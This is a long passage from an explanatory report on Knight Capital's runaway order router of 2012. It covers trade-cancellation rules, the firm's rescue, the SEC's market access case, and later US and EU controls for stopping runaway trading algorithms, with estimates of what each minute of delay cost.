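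The age of the mistakes is a weak defence, because the market access rule applied to Knight's controls in 2012, however old the code was. Varma's point about software practice is also compatible with a limit on the router's output, since programmers can leave repeated checks out of the router if the firm puts a separate check between the router and the market. JC recommended an independent gateway of this kind. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said in the SEC's press release that firms must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Knight had assessed its controls when the rule took effect in 2011 and concluded that they were sufficient, but it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

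## Which of the trades could be undone afterwards?

When the faulty orders ended at about 10:15 a.m., Knight could ask the exchanges to cancel its trades or trade out of the unwanted positions at whatever price it could get. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to find a buyer for almost everything else.

### The price test

Exchanges cancelled mistaken trades under the clearly erroneous rule, which was Rule 128 at the New York Stock Exchange. They compared a trade's price with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before it. According to the NYSE text, the difference required for cancellation depended on the stock's price and on how many stocks the error affected within five minutes.

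| Stocks affected | Reference price | Minimum difference during normal trading hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Up to $25 | 10% |
| 1 to 4 | Over $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| 1 to 4 | Over $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 | Any | 10% |
| 20 or more | Any | 30% |

An exchange officer made the decision, generally within 30 minutes of receiving a complaint and no later than the start of trading the next day. A firm could usually appeal to a panel of one exchange official and two representatives of member firms. When an error affected 20 or more stocks, the exchanges reviewed the trades on their own initiative, so Knight's chances did not depend on how fast it complained. In these cases the exchanges agreed on the reference prices together, and they could rule out appeals so that everyone would quickly know which trades stood.

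The 30 percent threshold was introduced after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many US stocks collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades at least 60 percent away from earlier prices, a figure they chose after the event. The SEC criticised that process as unclear in its September 2010 order approving the fixed thresholds (Federal Register, 2010). The order justifies a price test on the grounds that cancelling a trade is an extreme step, which exchanges had traditionally taken only when the price was so far from the market that both sides should have suspected a mistake.

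The 2010 version was a trial, due to expire on 31 July 2012, the day before Knight's error. The NYSE had applied on 20 July to extend it. Without the extension, the exchange would have had "greater discretion" over cancellations, according to *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2012) in the Federal Register. The older text allowed an officer to use a lower threshold in extraordinary circumstances, which would have given Knight grounds to argue for cancelling more trades.

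### Why only six stocks qualified

Knight's error affected 154 stocks, so the 30 percent threshold applied. Suppose the reference price of a stock was $40 and the router kept buying as the price rose. The exchange would cancel the purchases at $52 or more and let those below $52 stand, although Knight had intended none of them.

The NYSE reviewed trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in the six whose prices had swung by at least 30 percent in the first 45 minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* (2012). Even in those six, it cancelled only the trades made at the height of the volatility. One of the six was Wizzard Software, whose price had roughly quadrupled. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reports that Harley-Davidson fell 12 percent, from $43.23 to $37.84, and Abercrombie & Fitch rose 9 percent within minutes, both well short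 of the threshold.

If the router had traded only Harley-Davidson, the threshold would have been 5 percent. The rule made a widespread error harder to reverse than an error in a single stock. However, a lower threshold might have helped Knight less than these figures suggest, because the reference price was usually that of the previous trade. A router that moves a price a few cents at a time can push it down 12 percent without any trade being 5 percent below the one before.

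Rule 128 had a separate provision for system malfunctions, but the 2010 changes limited it to faults in the exchange's own systems, so a member firm's broken router did not qualify. The NYSE did cancel trades in a later case where it was itself at fault, after hundreds of stocks began trading without an opening auction price, as The Edge Singapore's *NYSE says certain trades to be cancelled after glitch at open* reports.

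### What cancellation does to the other side

Every trade Knight wanted to cancel had another firm or investor on the other side, and many of those counterparties had probably traded again since.

Suppose a market maker sold 1,000 shares to Knight at $11 and bought 1,000 from someone else at $10.90, making $100. If the exchange cancels the sale to Knight, the market maker still owns the shares it bought at $10.90. If the price has returned to $10, the market maker has lost $900 because of another firm's software. Until the exchange announces its decision, the market maker doesn't know whether it owns any shares, so it can't tell whether to sell.

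An exchange could avoid part of this problem by changing the price and letting the trade stand. At an adjusted price of $10.50, the market maker in the example would lose $400 but hold no unwanted shares. Four commenters on the 2010 rule preferred this approach, including Knight and Getco, a rival market maker. Getco warned that firms unsure of their positions may trade less when the market is volatile. The final rule let an officer adjust a trade only if it took place solely on that exchange and there were no similarly mispriced trades elsewhere at the time.

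### Schapiro's refusal

Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, called SEC chair Mary Schapiro on the afternoon of 1 August and said he hoped for some flexibility on the rule. She gave no view during the call, according to the Reuters report in Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012). The SEC then declined to make an exception.

That autumn, Schapiro explained that there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses from their technology mistakes" and that Knight needed to bear the costs itself. Financial Planning's *Schapiro: No "Concrete Plan" to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules* quotes these remarks and reports that she had no definite plans to change the rule. In her August statement, reproduced by CMS, she had also credited the clear cancellation rules with giving the market certainty.

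Joyce said he respected the decision but disagreed with it. Daily Herald's *Knight avoids collapse with $400 million lifeline* quotes him as saying that "by any definition this was an error" and that he would have liked more flexibility. Another argument for cancellation is that some firms had spotted the strange orders and traded to profit from them, so they would have lost only a windfall. Letting the trades stand also endangered a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that regulators were more concerned about Knight's capital loss than about the flash crash, according to a passage quoted in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012).

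The windfall argument has some merit, but an exchange would have had to sort through 4 million executions within a day to separate the opportunists from the firms that had kept trading in good faith. The danger to the wider market also seems to have been limited. The rating agency Fitch did not expect Knight's major trading partners to suffer large losses even if the firm went bankrupt, according to the Bloomberg report reprinted in MasterFeeds' *Knight Survives Another Day With Short-Term Financing* (2012).

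The exchanges and FINRA later agreed with Schapiro that a fixed test was needed. The Industry Working Group discussed changing the percentages but recommended no major revision, and it warned that more discretion would make market disruptions more likely and more severe. Its members included trading firms that could one day be in Knight's position and firms that might have been on the other side of Knight's trades.

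Joyce spoke to Schapiro again over the following weekend. By then, the rule's deadline for a decision had passed and Knight had agreed to sell its unwanted positions. If the exchanges had then cancelled Knight's purchases, Knight would still have owed the shares to its buyer.

### The sale to Goldman Sachs and the rescue

Knight did not want to sell the positions on the open market, according to CNBC's unnamed sources, so it waited until trading closed at 4 p.m. and looked for a single buyer. The investment bank Goldman Sachs bought them that evening in one large block. Goldman had plenty of bargaining power because some of the stocks were hard to trade and Knight was in a hurry. *All Eyes On Knight Capital Group Inc. (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (2012), a blog post relaying CNBC's account, says that Goldman "charged" Knight $440 million.

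That wording probably overstates Goldman's discount. The $440 million was Knight's whole loss on the positions, including what it lost because its own orders moved prices. No published figure separates that part of the loss from the discount. Goldman also had a reason to keep Knight in business, because Goldman was among the largest holders of Knight's convertible notes, which are debt that can be converted into shares.

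The sale ended Knight's exposure to further price changes, but the firm still had to pay for the loss. It had $365 million in cash at the end of June and about $70 million available on a credit line, which together came to slightly less than it had lost. Its share price fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days. Several large brokers sent their orders elsewhere, and by midday on Friday Knight's share of market making in Apple stock had dropped from about 20 percent to 2 percent. Short-term financing kept the firm operating until the weekend.

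On Monday 6 August, six investors put $400 million into Knight: Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade. In return they received the convertible shares, which would become about 267 million ordinary shares, or 73 percent of the company. Companies listed on the NYSE normally need a shareholder vote before selling such a large stake, but the exchange waived the vote because Knight's board had concluded that waiting would put the firm's survival at risk. In its notice of the deal, Knight Capital (2012) said that the trading loss had reduced confidence among customers and trading partners and then caused a liquidity crisis, or shortage of ready money.

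Customers returned quickly, and Knight's share of market making in Apple was back above 19 percent on the day of the rescue. Knight stayed independent only until the following summer, when it merged with Getco in what Henrico Dolfing (2019), a project management consultant, describes as a takeover by Getco. He thinks refusing to cancel the trades was fair to the people who had sold shares to Knight's computers in good faith.

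### Goldman's mistaken options orders

A year later, Goldman made a trading error of its own and had many of the resulting trades reversed. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error in one of its order routers sent thousands of unintended orders to the options exchanges. An option is a contract giving its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Goldman had meant the orders to stay inside its own system until a customer's order matched them. The error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1, according to the SEC.

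Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began cancelling those it had already sent, but about 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, executed within minutes of the opening. According to a summary of the SEC's order on the legal website JD Supra, Goldman could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million after the exchanges cancelled some trades and adjusted the prices of others. A source quoted by Reuters in HuffPost said about 80 percent of the erroneous contracts on the NYSE's two options markets were void.

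In *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013), the brokerage Themis Trading asked why Goldman had received relief when Knight had not. It suggested that exchanges might have treated options trades more generously because options had become far more profitable for them than shares. It offered no direct evidence for this and acknowledged that it might not have all the facts.

The difference in prices is a simpler explanation. A $1 trade in an option worth several dollars is obviously wrong, and Reuters described Goldman's trades as vastly out of line with the market. Knight's router mostly traded at or near the current market price, so few of its trades looked wrong individually. The rules also differed, as each options exchange had its own procedure, and officials spent hours reviewing the trades before deciding. Their decision reduced Goldman's losses at the expense of the firms on the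 other side, which Schapiro had refused to allow in Knight's case.

### Settlement is not a deadline for cancelling

Knight had three business days before the trades settled, but Rule 128 required the exchange to rule on cancellations by the start of trading on Thursday 2 August. After that, Knight could use the remaining time only to raise money, and the rescue did not come until the day payment was due.

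On the one-day timetable in force since May 2024, Knight would have owed the money on Thursday, four days before the investors paid. It would have needed an emergency loan overnight or a buyer for the whole firm almost immediately. The shorter interval helps everyone else, because it leaves less time for a trading partner to fail before paying. In 2012, the central clearing house for US shares guaranteed a trade only from midnight on the day after it took place, according to the Industry Working Group. Until then, firms that had traded with Knight bore the risk of its collapse.

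Near-immediate settlement would leave a firm no time to borrow after a trade, so it would need the cash or shares beforehand. This could act as a crude limit on a runaway router, because trading would stop when the firm ran out of either. The firm would gain no new right to cancel trades, and reversing one would mean recovering cash and shares that had already changed hands.

Longer trading hours would affect selling unwanted positions more than cancelling trades. Knight negotiated with Goldman after the main market had closed. In a market that traded through the night, prices could have kept moving against Knight while it looked for a buyer.

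## Which rules came before the collapse, and which came after?

The main US rule against runaway orders was already in force when Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, 21 months before the collapse. The exchanges' kill switches and several other rules came later.

| Date | Rule | Who must follow it | Steps it shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Market access rule (US) | Brokers with direct access to exchanges | Deciding and stopping |
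| From 2012 | Exchange kill switches (US) | Nobody; member firms choose whether to use them | Detecting, deciding and stopping |
| 2014 | Regulation SCI (US) | Exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading venues | Detecting and stopping, for faults in their own systems |
| Proposed 2015, withdrawn 2020 | Regulation AT (US futures) | Nobody; it never took effect | Would have shortened deciding and stopping |
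| 2017 | RTS 6 (EU, and later also UK) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Detecting, deciding and stopping |

None of these rules gives a firm the right to reverse a completed trade, which depends on the exchanges' separate cancellation rules.

### What the market access rule requires

The rule applies when a broker trades for customers or with its own money, and when customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identification. According to the SEC, the broker needs controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. The broker chooses these controls, but the rule sets out what some of them must achieve.

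The broker must set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and block orders that exceed them. If Knight had limited the growth of its total positions to $500 million above their usual level, an automatic block would have ended the trading in less than three and a half minutes, assuming the unwanted positions grew at an even pace. With such a limit, the firm decides in advance when to stop, so nobody has to find the fault or agree on a shutdown while the losses grow.

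The broker's controls must also block erroneous orders by catching those with an unreasonable price or size, whether individually or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates. Knight's executions averaged only about 100 shares, mostly near the market price. A check on each order by itself would have passed nearly all of them, but a check for duplicates or for total size over a short period could have caught them.

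The rule also requires the broker to keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. These duties give the firm a regular chance to find a missing control before anything goes wrong, though they cannot stop a faulty order.

Brokers had to comply with the first parts of the rule by 14 July 2011 and with the rest by 30 November 2011. All of it therefore applied to Knight for at least eight months before the collapse.

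### How Knight concluded that it complied

Knight's compliance department began to assess the firm's controls before the July 2011 deadline. Its staff talked to the business and technology units, listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The participants concluded that Knight satisfied the rule.

This method could not show that a control was missing, such as one on the orders leaving the router. The assessment did not cover how the router might malfunction. It also missed that PMON, the main risk monitor, could not block orders beyond the firm's capital limit, even though the rule required such a block. Staff did not document the assessment well enough for later reviewers to notice these gaps.

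In August 2011 Knight adopted written procedures for regular reviews, but its staff disagreed about whether some of them required evaluating the firm's controls or only identifying them. One procedure, meant to test whether the controls were reasonable, did not cover controls that reject duplicate orders or orders beyond the firm's capital limit, the two kinds most relevant to the later failure.

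The written description of the controls was also incomplete. A September 2011 version left out the Electronic Trading Group, which produced a large share of Knight's orders. A revised January 2012 draft covered parts of that group but omitted the Lead Market Making desk and other important systems. Reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the document before they could evaluate the controls.

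Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, while staff were still adding key systems to the description. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees, all of whom believed Knight was in compliance, had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar mistake. The SEC still treated the wording as a violation, though a correctly worded certificate would have been untrue because Knight's controls did not comply.

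### The $7.5 million warning

The Lead Market Making desk caused the test-data error of October 2011. In response, Knight limited the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after an execution, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist.

The second change was an automatic stop, which the router lacked. So ten months before the collapse, Knight had recognised that one of its systems should halt by itself when it traded unexpectedly, but it applied the idea only to the system that had already failed.

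The desk did not appear in the written description of Knight's controls until July 2012, nine months after its error. Anyone using that document to look for weaknesses before then would have missed a desk with a recent record of costly mistakes.

### The $12 million penalty

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about 2.6 percent of its trading loss, to settle the SEC's case. The SEC also censured the firm and ordered it to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how it responded to incidents, and whether its capital limits could automatically block orders.

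The charges covered the router's missing controls, the unconnected position limit, the weak procedures, and the flawed reviews and certificate. The SEC also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules, because the router had sold shares Knight did not own without marking the orders as short sales or first establishing that Knight could borrow the shares.

The SEC called the violations wilful, which in US securities law means that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule.

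The Knight case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, but exchanges had already enforced the rule against their members. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, cites a Nasdaq case against Jefferies in December 2011 and a Chicago Board Options Exchange case against Woodmere Trading in September 2012. The Jefferies case came three months before Knight's chief executive signed the certificate, so brokers already had some evidence that regulators took the rule seriously.

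WilmerHale also pointed out that the SEC had never issued formal guidance on the rule. Several of the SEC's findings, such as those on installing code and retesting old code, resembled requirements in Regulation SCI, which the SEC had proposed in March 2013 but not yet adopted. This gives some support to critics such as Varma and Allspaw, who thought the SEC had judged Knight by standards that were unclear in advance. For example, a broker reading the rule in 2011 would have been unlikely to learn from it that a second technician should check every installation.

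The rule expressly required controls that prevent orders beyond the capital limit, and Knight had none for the firm as a whole, so the criticism does not apply to this part of the rule. If Knight had followed it, the firm could have broken every unwritten standard for installing software and still lost much less.

### The roundtable and the exchanges' kill switches

On 2 October 2012 the SEC held a public roundtable on trading technology. The morning panel discussed how to prevent errors and the afternoon panel how to "detect, limit, and stop" them, according to the advance agenda (SEC, 2012). The speakers included the technology chiefs of Getco and TD Ameritrade, two firms that had invested in Knight in August.

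The kill switch was a key result of the roundtable, according to *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*, an article on the financial news site Markets Media. Four exchange operators, including the NYSE's parent and Nasdaq, had said in September that they were ready to watch for unusually high volumes from their members and to install kill switches. Two of them, Direct Edge and BATS, introduced automatic and manual versions soon after the roundtable. The article suggests that the exchanges may have hoped to avoid stricter legislation.

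Nasdaq took longer, filing its rule in February 2014 and planning to offer the switch from 1 March, 19 months after Knight's collapse. The NYSE's parent company was also still planning a switch, according to the trade publication Compliance Week.

The Nasdaq filing, published by the SEC (2014), explains how the switch works. A member firm sets a limit on its exposure for each identification code it trades under. Nasdaq e-mails the firm when its trades reach 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 percent of the limit. If the firm exceeds the limit, Nasdaq blocks new orders and cancels open ones, except some already committed to an auction. Before it can trade again, the firm must explain to Nasdaq what triggered the switch and why it is safe to resume.

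The e-mails can speed up detection because they do not depend on the firm's own monitor, which ran late in Knight's case. The automatic cut-off reduces the time it takes to decide to stop and to carry out the stop. Requiring an explanation makes it harder for a firm to restart a faulty program before anyone understands the fault.

However, the switch is optional and covers only trading on Nasdaq. If a firm set a limit of $100 million on each of five exchanges, a faulty router could build up $500 million across them before the last switch cut it off. A firm that uses one identification code for several trading desks also cannot set a separate limit for each desk. One faulty program could shut down all of them, so the firm has a reason to set a high limit.

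Critics cited by Markets Media expected some firms to set limits so high they would never take effect, and others doubted that the switches would act quickly enough. Critics also thought an exchange would struggle to tell a runaway program from a firm with many genuine orders. Nasdaq's design partly avoids this last problem because the exchange applies a limit the firm has chosen instead of judging the orders itself.

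The technology itself was not new. Nasdaq had offered optional pre-trade controls since 2002, eight years before the SEC adopted the market access rule.

### Regulation SCI

The SEC adopted Regulation SCI, short for Systems Compliance and Integrity, in November 2014. It applies to exchanges, clearing houses and other central market institutions, and to alternative trading systems that handle enough volume. Alternative trading systems are trading venues outside the exchanges, often owned by brokers. All these organisations must have procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their important systems. They must also correct system failures and report serious ones to the SEC.

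Regulation SCI requires exchanges to monitor their systems and correct faults, which should help them detect and stop faults sooner. It does not require kill switches, and it does not apply to brokers in general. It therefore does not cover an order router like Knight's, or speed up the detection and stopping of a fault inside a trading firm.

Regulators had reason to focus on exchanges even after a broker's collapse, because exchanges had serious failures of their own. BATS had one in 2012 during its own initial public offering. In August 2013, a fault in the systems that distribute prices disrupted trading on Nasdaq for three hours. But because the new rules focused on exchanges, the market access rule, which Knight had broken, remained the main US requirement for a broker's own router.

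### Regulation AT

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, had also acted before the collapse. In April 2012, it required certain firms that settle futures trades to set risk limits and automatically check automated orders against them.

Knight's failure was one of the events that led the CFTC to consider going further. In September 2013 it published its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, a long list of questions for the industry. The release argues that regulators had to reconsider older safeguards because those safeguards relied on human judgment and speed. It covers limits on the rate of messages and executions, maximum order sizes, and procedures for testing and supervising trading programs.

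The CFTC also asked where to place such controls. One option was a third-party "hub" that orders for several exchanges would pass through. The hub could solve the problem of separate kill switches by applying one limit to a firm's total trading, but it would also be another system that could fail.

Regulation AT, which the CFTC proposed in 2015, would have required many of these controls for automated futures trading, including pre-trade limits and a way to cancel orders and block new ones. Firms would also have had to keep their source code available for inspection, which many strongly opposed because the code contains their trading strategies. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and later that year adopted broader principles, which require futures exchanges to make their own rules for preventing and limiting disruptions from electronic trading.

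### RTS 6 in the European Union

European regulators' guidelines on automated trading took effect in May 2012, three months before Knight's collapse. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, later set more detailed and binding requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Many of these requirements address problems that Knight's staff faced on 1 August.

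A firm's monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of unexpected trading by an algorithm. The firm must also test each year whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. Such a test might have exposed the delays in PMON. If trading venues supply records in real time, the firm must immediately compare them with its own.

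At its average rate, Knight's router would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds and built up about $12 million in unwanted positions, six times the limit on the account that held them. An alert does not stop trading by itself, and although RTS 6 requires staff to act "as soon as possible" after one, it sets no time limit.

Other requirements should make the decision easier. The firm must be able to identify which algorithm was responsible for each order, which Knight's staff could not do quickly. Exchanges must be able to reach the firm's monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test these contacts. It must also train staff in its emergency plans and test the plans every year. The plans must cover shutting down an algorithm and managing the positions left behind, so RTS 6 helps a firm prepare to unwind them, but it gives the firm no right to cancel trades.

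A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates EU market regulators, explained this duty in *Kill functionality* (2017). A firm does not need one physical button or one piece of software for all its systems, and it can combine switches with procedures. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, so a firm cannot require several departments to each agree before their own orders stop.

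Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the faulty router kept sending new orders, most of which presumably executed almost at once. Knight would also have had to shut the router down or block its output, so the separate requirement for shutdown arrangements matters.

The part of RTS 6 most relevant to a fault like Knight's is an automatic limit on repetition. After a number of repeated executions chosen by the firm, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it on again. If Knight had set a limit of 1,000 for the whole router, it would have reached that limit in less than a second at its average rate of trading on 1 August. A limit that low might also have interrupted normal business, so a firm has to know how often its program repeats a trade on a busy day.

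RTS 6 offers weaker protection against the original installation error. It requires a designated person to review any important change before the firm makes it. Knight's planned change might have passed such a review, because the mistake happened later, during installation.

RTS 6 is more specific than the market access rule, and an inspector can easily check whether a firm's alerts arrive within five seconds. That answers part of Allspaw's complaint that firms can interpret a word like "appropriate" in many ways. But firms still choose many of the most important numbers themselves, including the limit on repeated trades, and a badly chosen number may satisfy the wording of either rule without limiting the damage from an error.

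### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. Its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, publishes the current UK version as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The article on annual self-assessment changed on 23 October 2025, but it still requires the risk management function to write a report on the firm's algorithms and controls, and senior management to approve it. If the firm has internal auditors, they must check the report. Knight's reviews had relied on approval from senior staff of the business units under review.

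Two months earlier, on 21 August 2025, the FCA had published a review of how trading firms follow these rules. It introduced no new requirements, but firms should expect continued scrutiny, according to *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, a commentary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. According to a summary by CMS, most of the firms understood their obligations, but their compliance varied considerably, even after allowing for differences in size and complexity. Knight's staff had also believed that they understood the rule that applied to them.

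In April 2023, the US SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to more organisations, including some of the largest brokers. It withdrew this and 13 other proposals on 12 June 2025. Any future attempt will need a new proposal, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*.

In June 2026, the SEC proposed amending the market access rule as part of a plan to abolish the order protection rule. The order protection rule is meant to stop trading venues from executing orders at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. The market access rule is one of several that refer to it or to related terms, so the proposal includes "conforming" amendments to them, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). Such amendments keep rules consistent with one another and would not normally change what a broker's risk controls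 must do. The public had until 17 August 2026 to comment, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026).

Removing the order protection rule could matter more for routers than amending the market access rule. The SEC wrote in its proposal that brokers would have more freedom in where they send child orders. Morrison Foerster expects that firms may have to change their routing logic as a result. Such changes carry risk, as Knight's update for the retail program showed.

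On the same day as the proposal, the SEC gave the industry an extra year, until November 2027, to adapt to separate rules on price increments and trading fees. It was concerned that too many technology changes were due in 2026 and wanted to reduce the risk of operational failures.

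## How quickly must a runaway system be stopped, and what should stop it?

Neither RTS 6 nor the US market access rule sets a deadline for stopping a runaway program. A sensible deadline depends on how fast the program builds up unwanted positions and how much the firm would lose closing them. Knight's figures give a rough value for both.

### The cost of each minute

A firm can estimate its loss from a runaway trading program by multiplying three quantities:

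Loss = rate of position growth × response time × cost of unwinding each dollar

The rate is the value of the unwanted shares the program adds each minute, counting long and short positions together. The cost of unwinding is the fraction of that value the firm has lost by the time it closes the positions.

By the SEC's figures, Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute to reach $6.65 billion. Its trading loss was about 7 percent of that total, so each minute of faulty trading cost about $10 million.

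| Trading stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6,650 million | $458 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 seconds | $12 million | Under $1 million |

The last three rows are only an illustration. They are calculated as if the positions grew at a constant rate and every dollar cost the same to unwind, but Knight's trading probably met neither condition.

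A large position usually costs more per dollar to unwind than a small one, because the firm pushes the price further against itself. If the cost per dollar rose in direct proportion to the position, the loss would grow with the square of the response time. Stopping after five minutes, a ninth of the actual time, would then have cost Knight about $5.6 million, or one eighty-first of its loss, instead of the $51 million it would have lost if losses grew in proportion to time. The true figure would probably have been between the two. With a smaller position, Knight might have avoided having to sell everything in one hurried block. But some of its stocks were hard to trade, and a few minutes of heavy buying can move the price of such stocks a long way.

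Knight's losses probably grew at an uneven rate. Volume on the New York Stock Exchange was only slightly above normal in the first minute and peaked at 9:58. If Knight's positions had grown by $40 million a minute until 9:45 and by about $200 million a minute after that, the first five minutes would have cost about $14 million in total, as much as each minute after 9:45. Knight's staff may have raised the rate when they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Repairing a program while it trades therefore takes time and can also increase the loss in each remaining minute.

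### A speed limit on the program

A firm can't make its staff respond in five seconds, but it can limit how fast a program builds up positions. Rearranging the calculation gives the highest safe speed:

Maximum rate = acceptable loss ÷ (response time × cost of unwinding each dollar)

Suppose a firm can bear a loss of $10 million and its staff need five minutes to stop a program. If unwinding costs as much per dollar of positions as it cost Knight, the firm can afford about $145 million of unwanted positions. The program may therefore add no more than about $29 million of them a minute, a fifth of Knight's average rate.

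A five-minute response may be too optimistic. Tyler Capital, the well-prepared London firm that lost its monitoring cables in 2017, took almost 30 minutes to use its kill switch. With that response time, the maximum falls to under $5 million a minute. At Knight's rate of loss, staff would have had just under a minute to stop the system before losses reached $10 million, and the exchange did not call until about 9:35.

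The result depends heavily on the cost of unwinding. If that cost rose in proportion to the position, as in the example above, the limit for a five-minute response would be almost $200 million a minute, and Knight's average rate would have been within it. A firm learns the true cost only after unwinding the positions, so planning with the higher estimate is safer.

A firm must also choose what to limit. The Chicago Fed's 2012 study *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* lists four controls that might have helped contain Knight's loss: a limit on orders in a given period, a limit on positions during the day, a limit on losses, and a kill switch.

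A limit on orders slows a runaway program but doesn't stop it, and it must be loose enough to allow genuine orders on a busy day. A limit on the growth of unwanted positions can be much tighter, because a router that passes shares on to customers should leave the firm holding few itself. Knight's unconnected $2 million limit on the 33 Account was a position limit of this kind. Unwinding $2 million of shares at the percentage loss Knight actually took would have cost about $140,000.

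A limit on losses may stop a runaway system too late. If a router buys 1,000 shares while pushing the price from $10.00 to $10.40, it might pay $10.20 on average. At the latest price, the shares show a $200 profit. The loss appears only when the firm tries to sell them and the price falls.

Position limits also need to include orders that have not yet executed. Suppose a program has a limit of 1,000 shares, already holds 900 and has open orders for 200 more. A check that counts only completed trades would allow another order for 100, and the firm could end up with 1,200. FIA recommends counting both completed trades and open orders, as does Hudson River Trading (2012), an automated trading firm that wrote to the SEC after the agency's roundtable on trading technology.

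### Peak Net Notional Exposure

In their September 2012 letter, the exchanges proposed a limit that they would enforce themselves, based on what the Industry Working Group called "Peak Net Notional Exposure". The exchange would add up the values of a firm's net positions in each stock, counting both long and short positions as positive.

In the group's example, a firm buys 100 shares of XYZ at $10 and sells 40, leaving it $600 long. It also sells short 100 shares of ABC at $5 and buys back 20, leaving it $400 short. Its exposure is $1,000.

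Other ways of counting the same trades give very different totals. Subtracting the short position from the long one gives only $200, and would have hidden most of Knight's exposure. Adding up every purchase and sale gives $2,000, and would penalise a market maker that buys and sells the same shares all day but ends up holding almost none. At the SEC's roundtable, the NYSE's head of operations, Lou Pastina, described a kill switch triggered by trading volume, according to Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle* (2012). A volume trigger would also penalise that market maker.

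Under the proposal, a firm would agree exposure limits with each exchange, either for one connection or for several together. The exchange would send automatic alerts when exposure reached set percentages of the limit. The firm would then investigate the cause and could raise the limit if appropriate. If exposure exceeded the limit, the exchange would shut down the firm's trading session. Trading could resume only after an authorised person at the firm gave verbal confirmation and the exchange accepted it.

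The group wanted these limits to be mandatory for every broker that belonged to an exchange, whereas the switch Nasdaq introduced in 2014 was optional. The group wrote that preliminary data showed the system would have helped in recent events, but gave no figures.

Letting staff raise a limit after an alert is a weak point. Knight's staff knew early that large positions were building up, but not why. Someone who attributed them to a busy first day of the new retail program could have raised the limit and prolonged the error.

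The proposal also allowed exchanges to adjust the limits according to overall trading volume, so that a busy day would not cause false alarms. But a runaway program adds to that volume, so with this adjustment, Knight's own trading on 1 August could have raised the limit meant to stop it.

### What one exchange can see

If Knight had agreed on a $500 million limit with one exchange and the router had sent all its orders there, then at the average rate an alert at half the limit would have gone out 1 minute 41 seconds after the start. The shutdown would have come at 3 minutes 23 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $34 million.

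The router traded on several venues. If it had divided its trading equally among five exchanges, each with the same limit, the first alerts would have gone out after about eight and a half minutes and the shutdowns would have come after almost 17 minutes. By then, Knight would have held $2.5 billion in unwanted positions and lost about $172 million.

The group suggested that an exchange could confidentially notify the others when it halted a firm. This would help if the router favoured one exchange. If half the trading went to one exchange, that exchange would reach its $500 million limit in just under seven minutes, when the total across all exchanges was about $1 billion. The other exchanges could then decide whether to stop the firm too.

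The same partial view can produce false alarms. If a firm buys $50 million of a stock on one exchange and sells the same amount on another, it has no net position, but each exchange counts an exposure of $50 million. Hudson River Trading warned that a firm's exposure limits could add up to several billion dollars across all exchanges, even if the firm had to set aside only tens of millions in capital against its real risk. Limits high enough for normal business may therefore be too high to contain an error. At Knight's average rate, a program would take about 20 minutes to reach $3 billion, and by then it would have lost more than $200 million.

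A central clearing house could solve this problem because it receives trades from many exchanges. Robert Gasser argued for an overall limit at the clearing house during a Senate hearing in December 2012 (Senate Banking Committee, *Computerized Trading Venues*, 2013). Gasser ran ITG, a broker that kept capital on deposit there. He worried that a firm like Knight could use up its own capital and leave the clearing house to draw on everyone else's.

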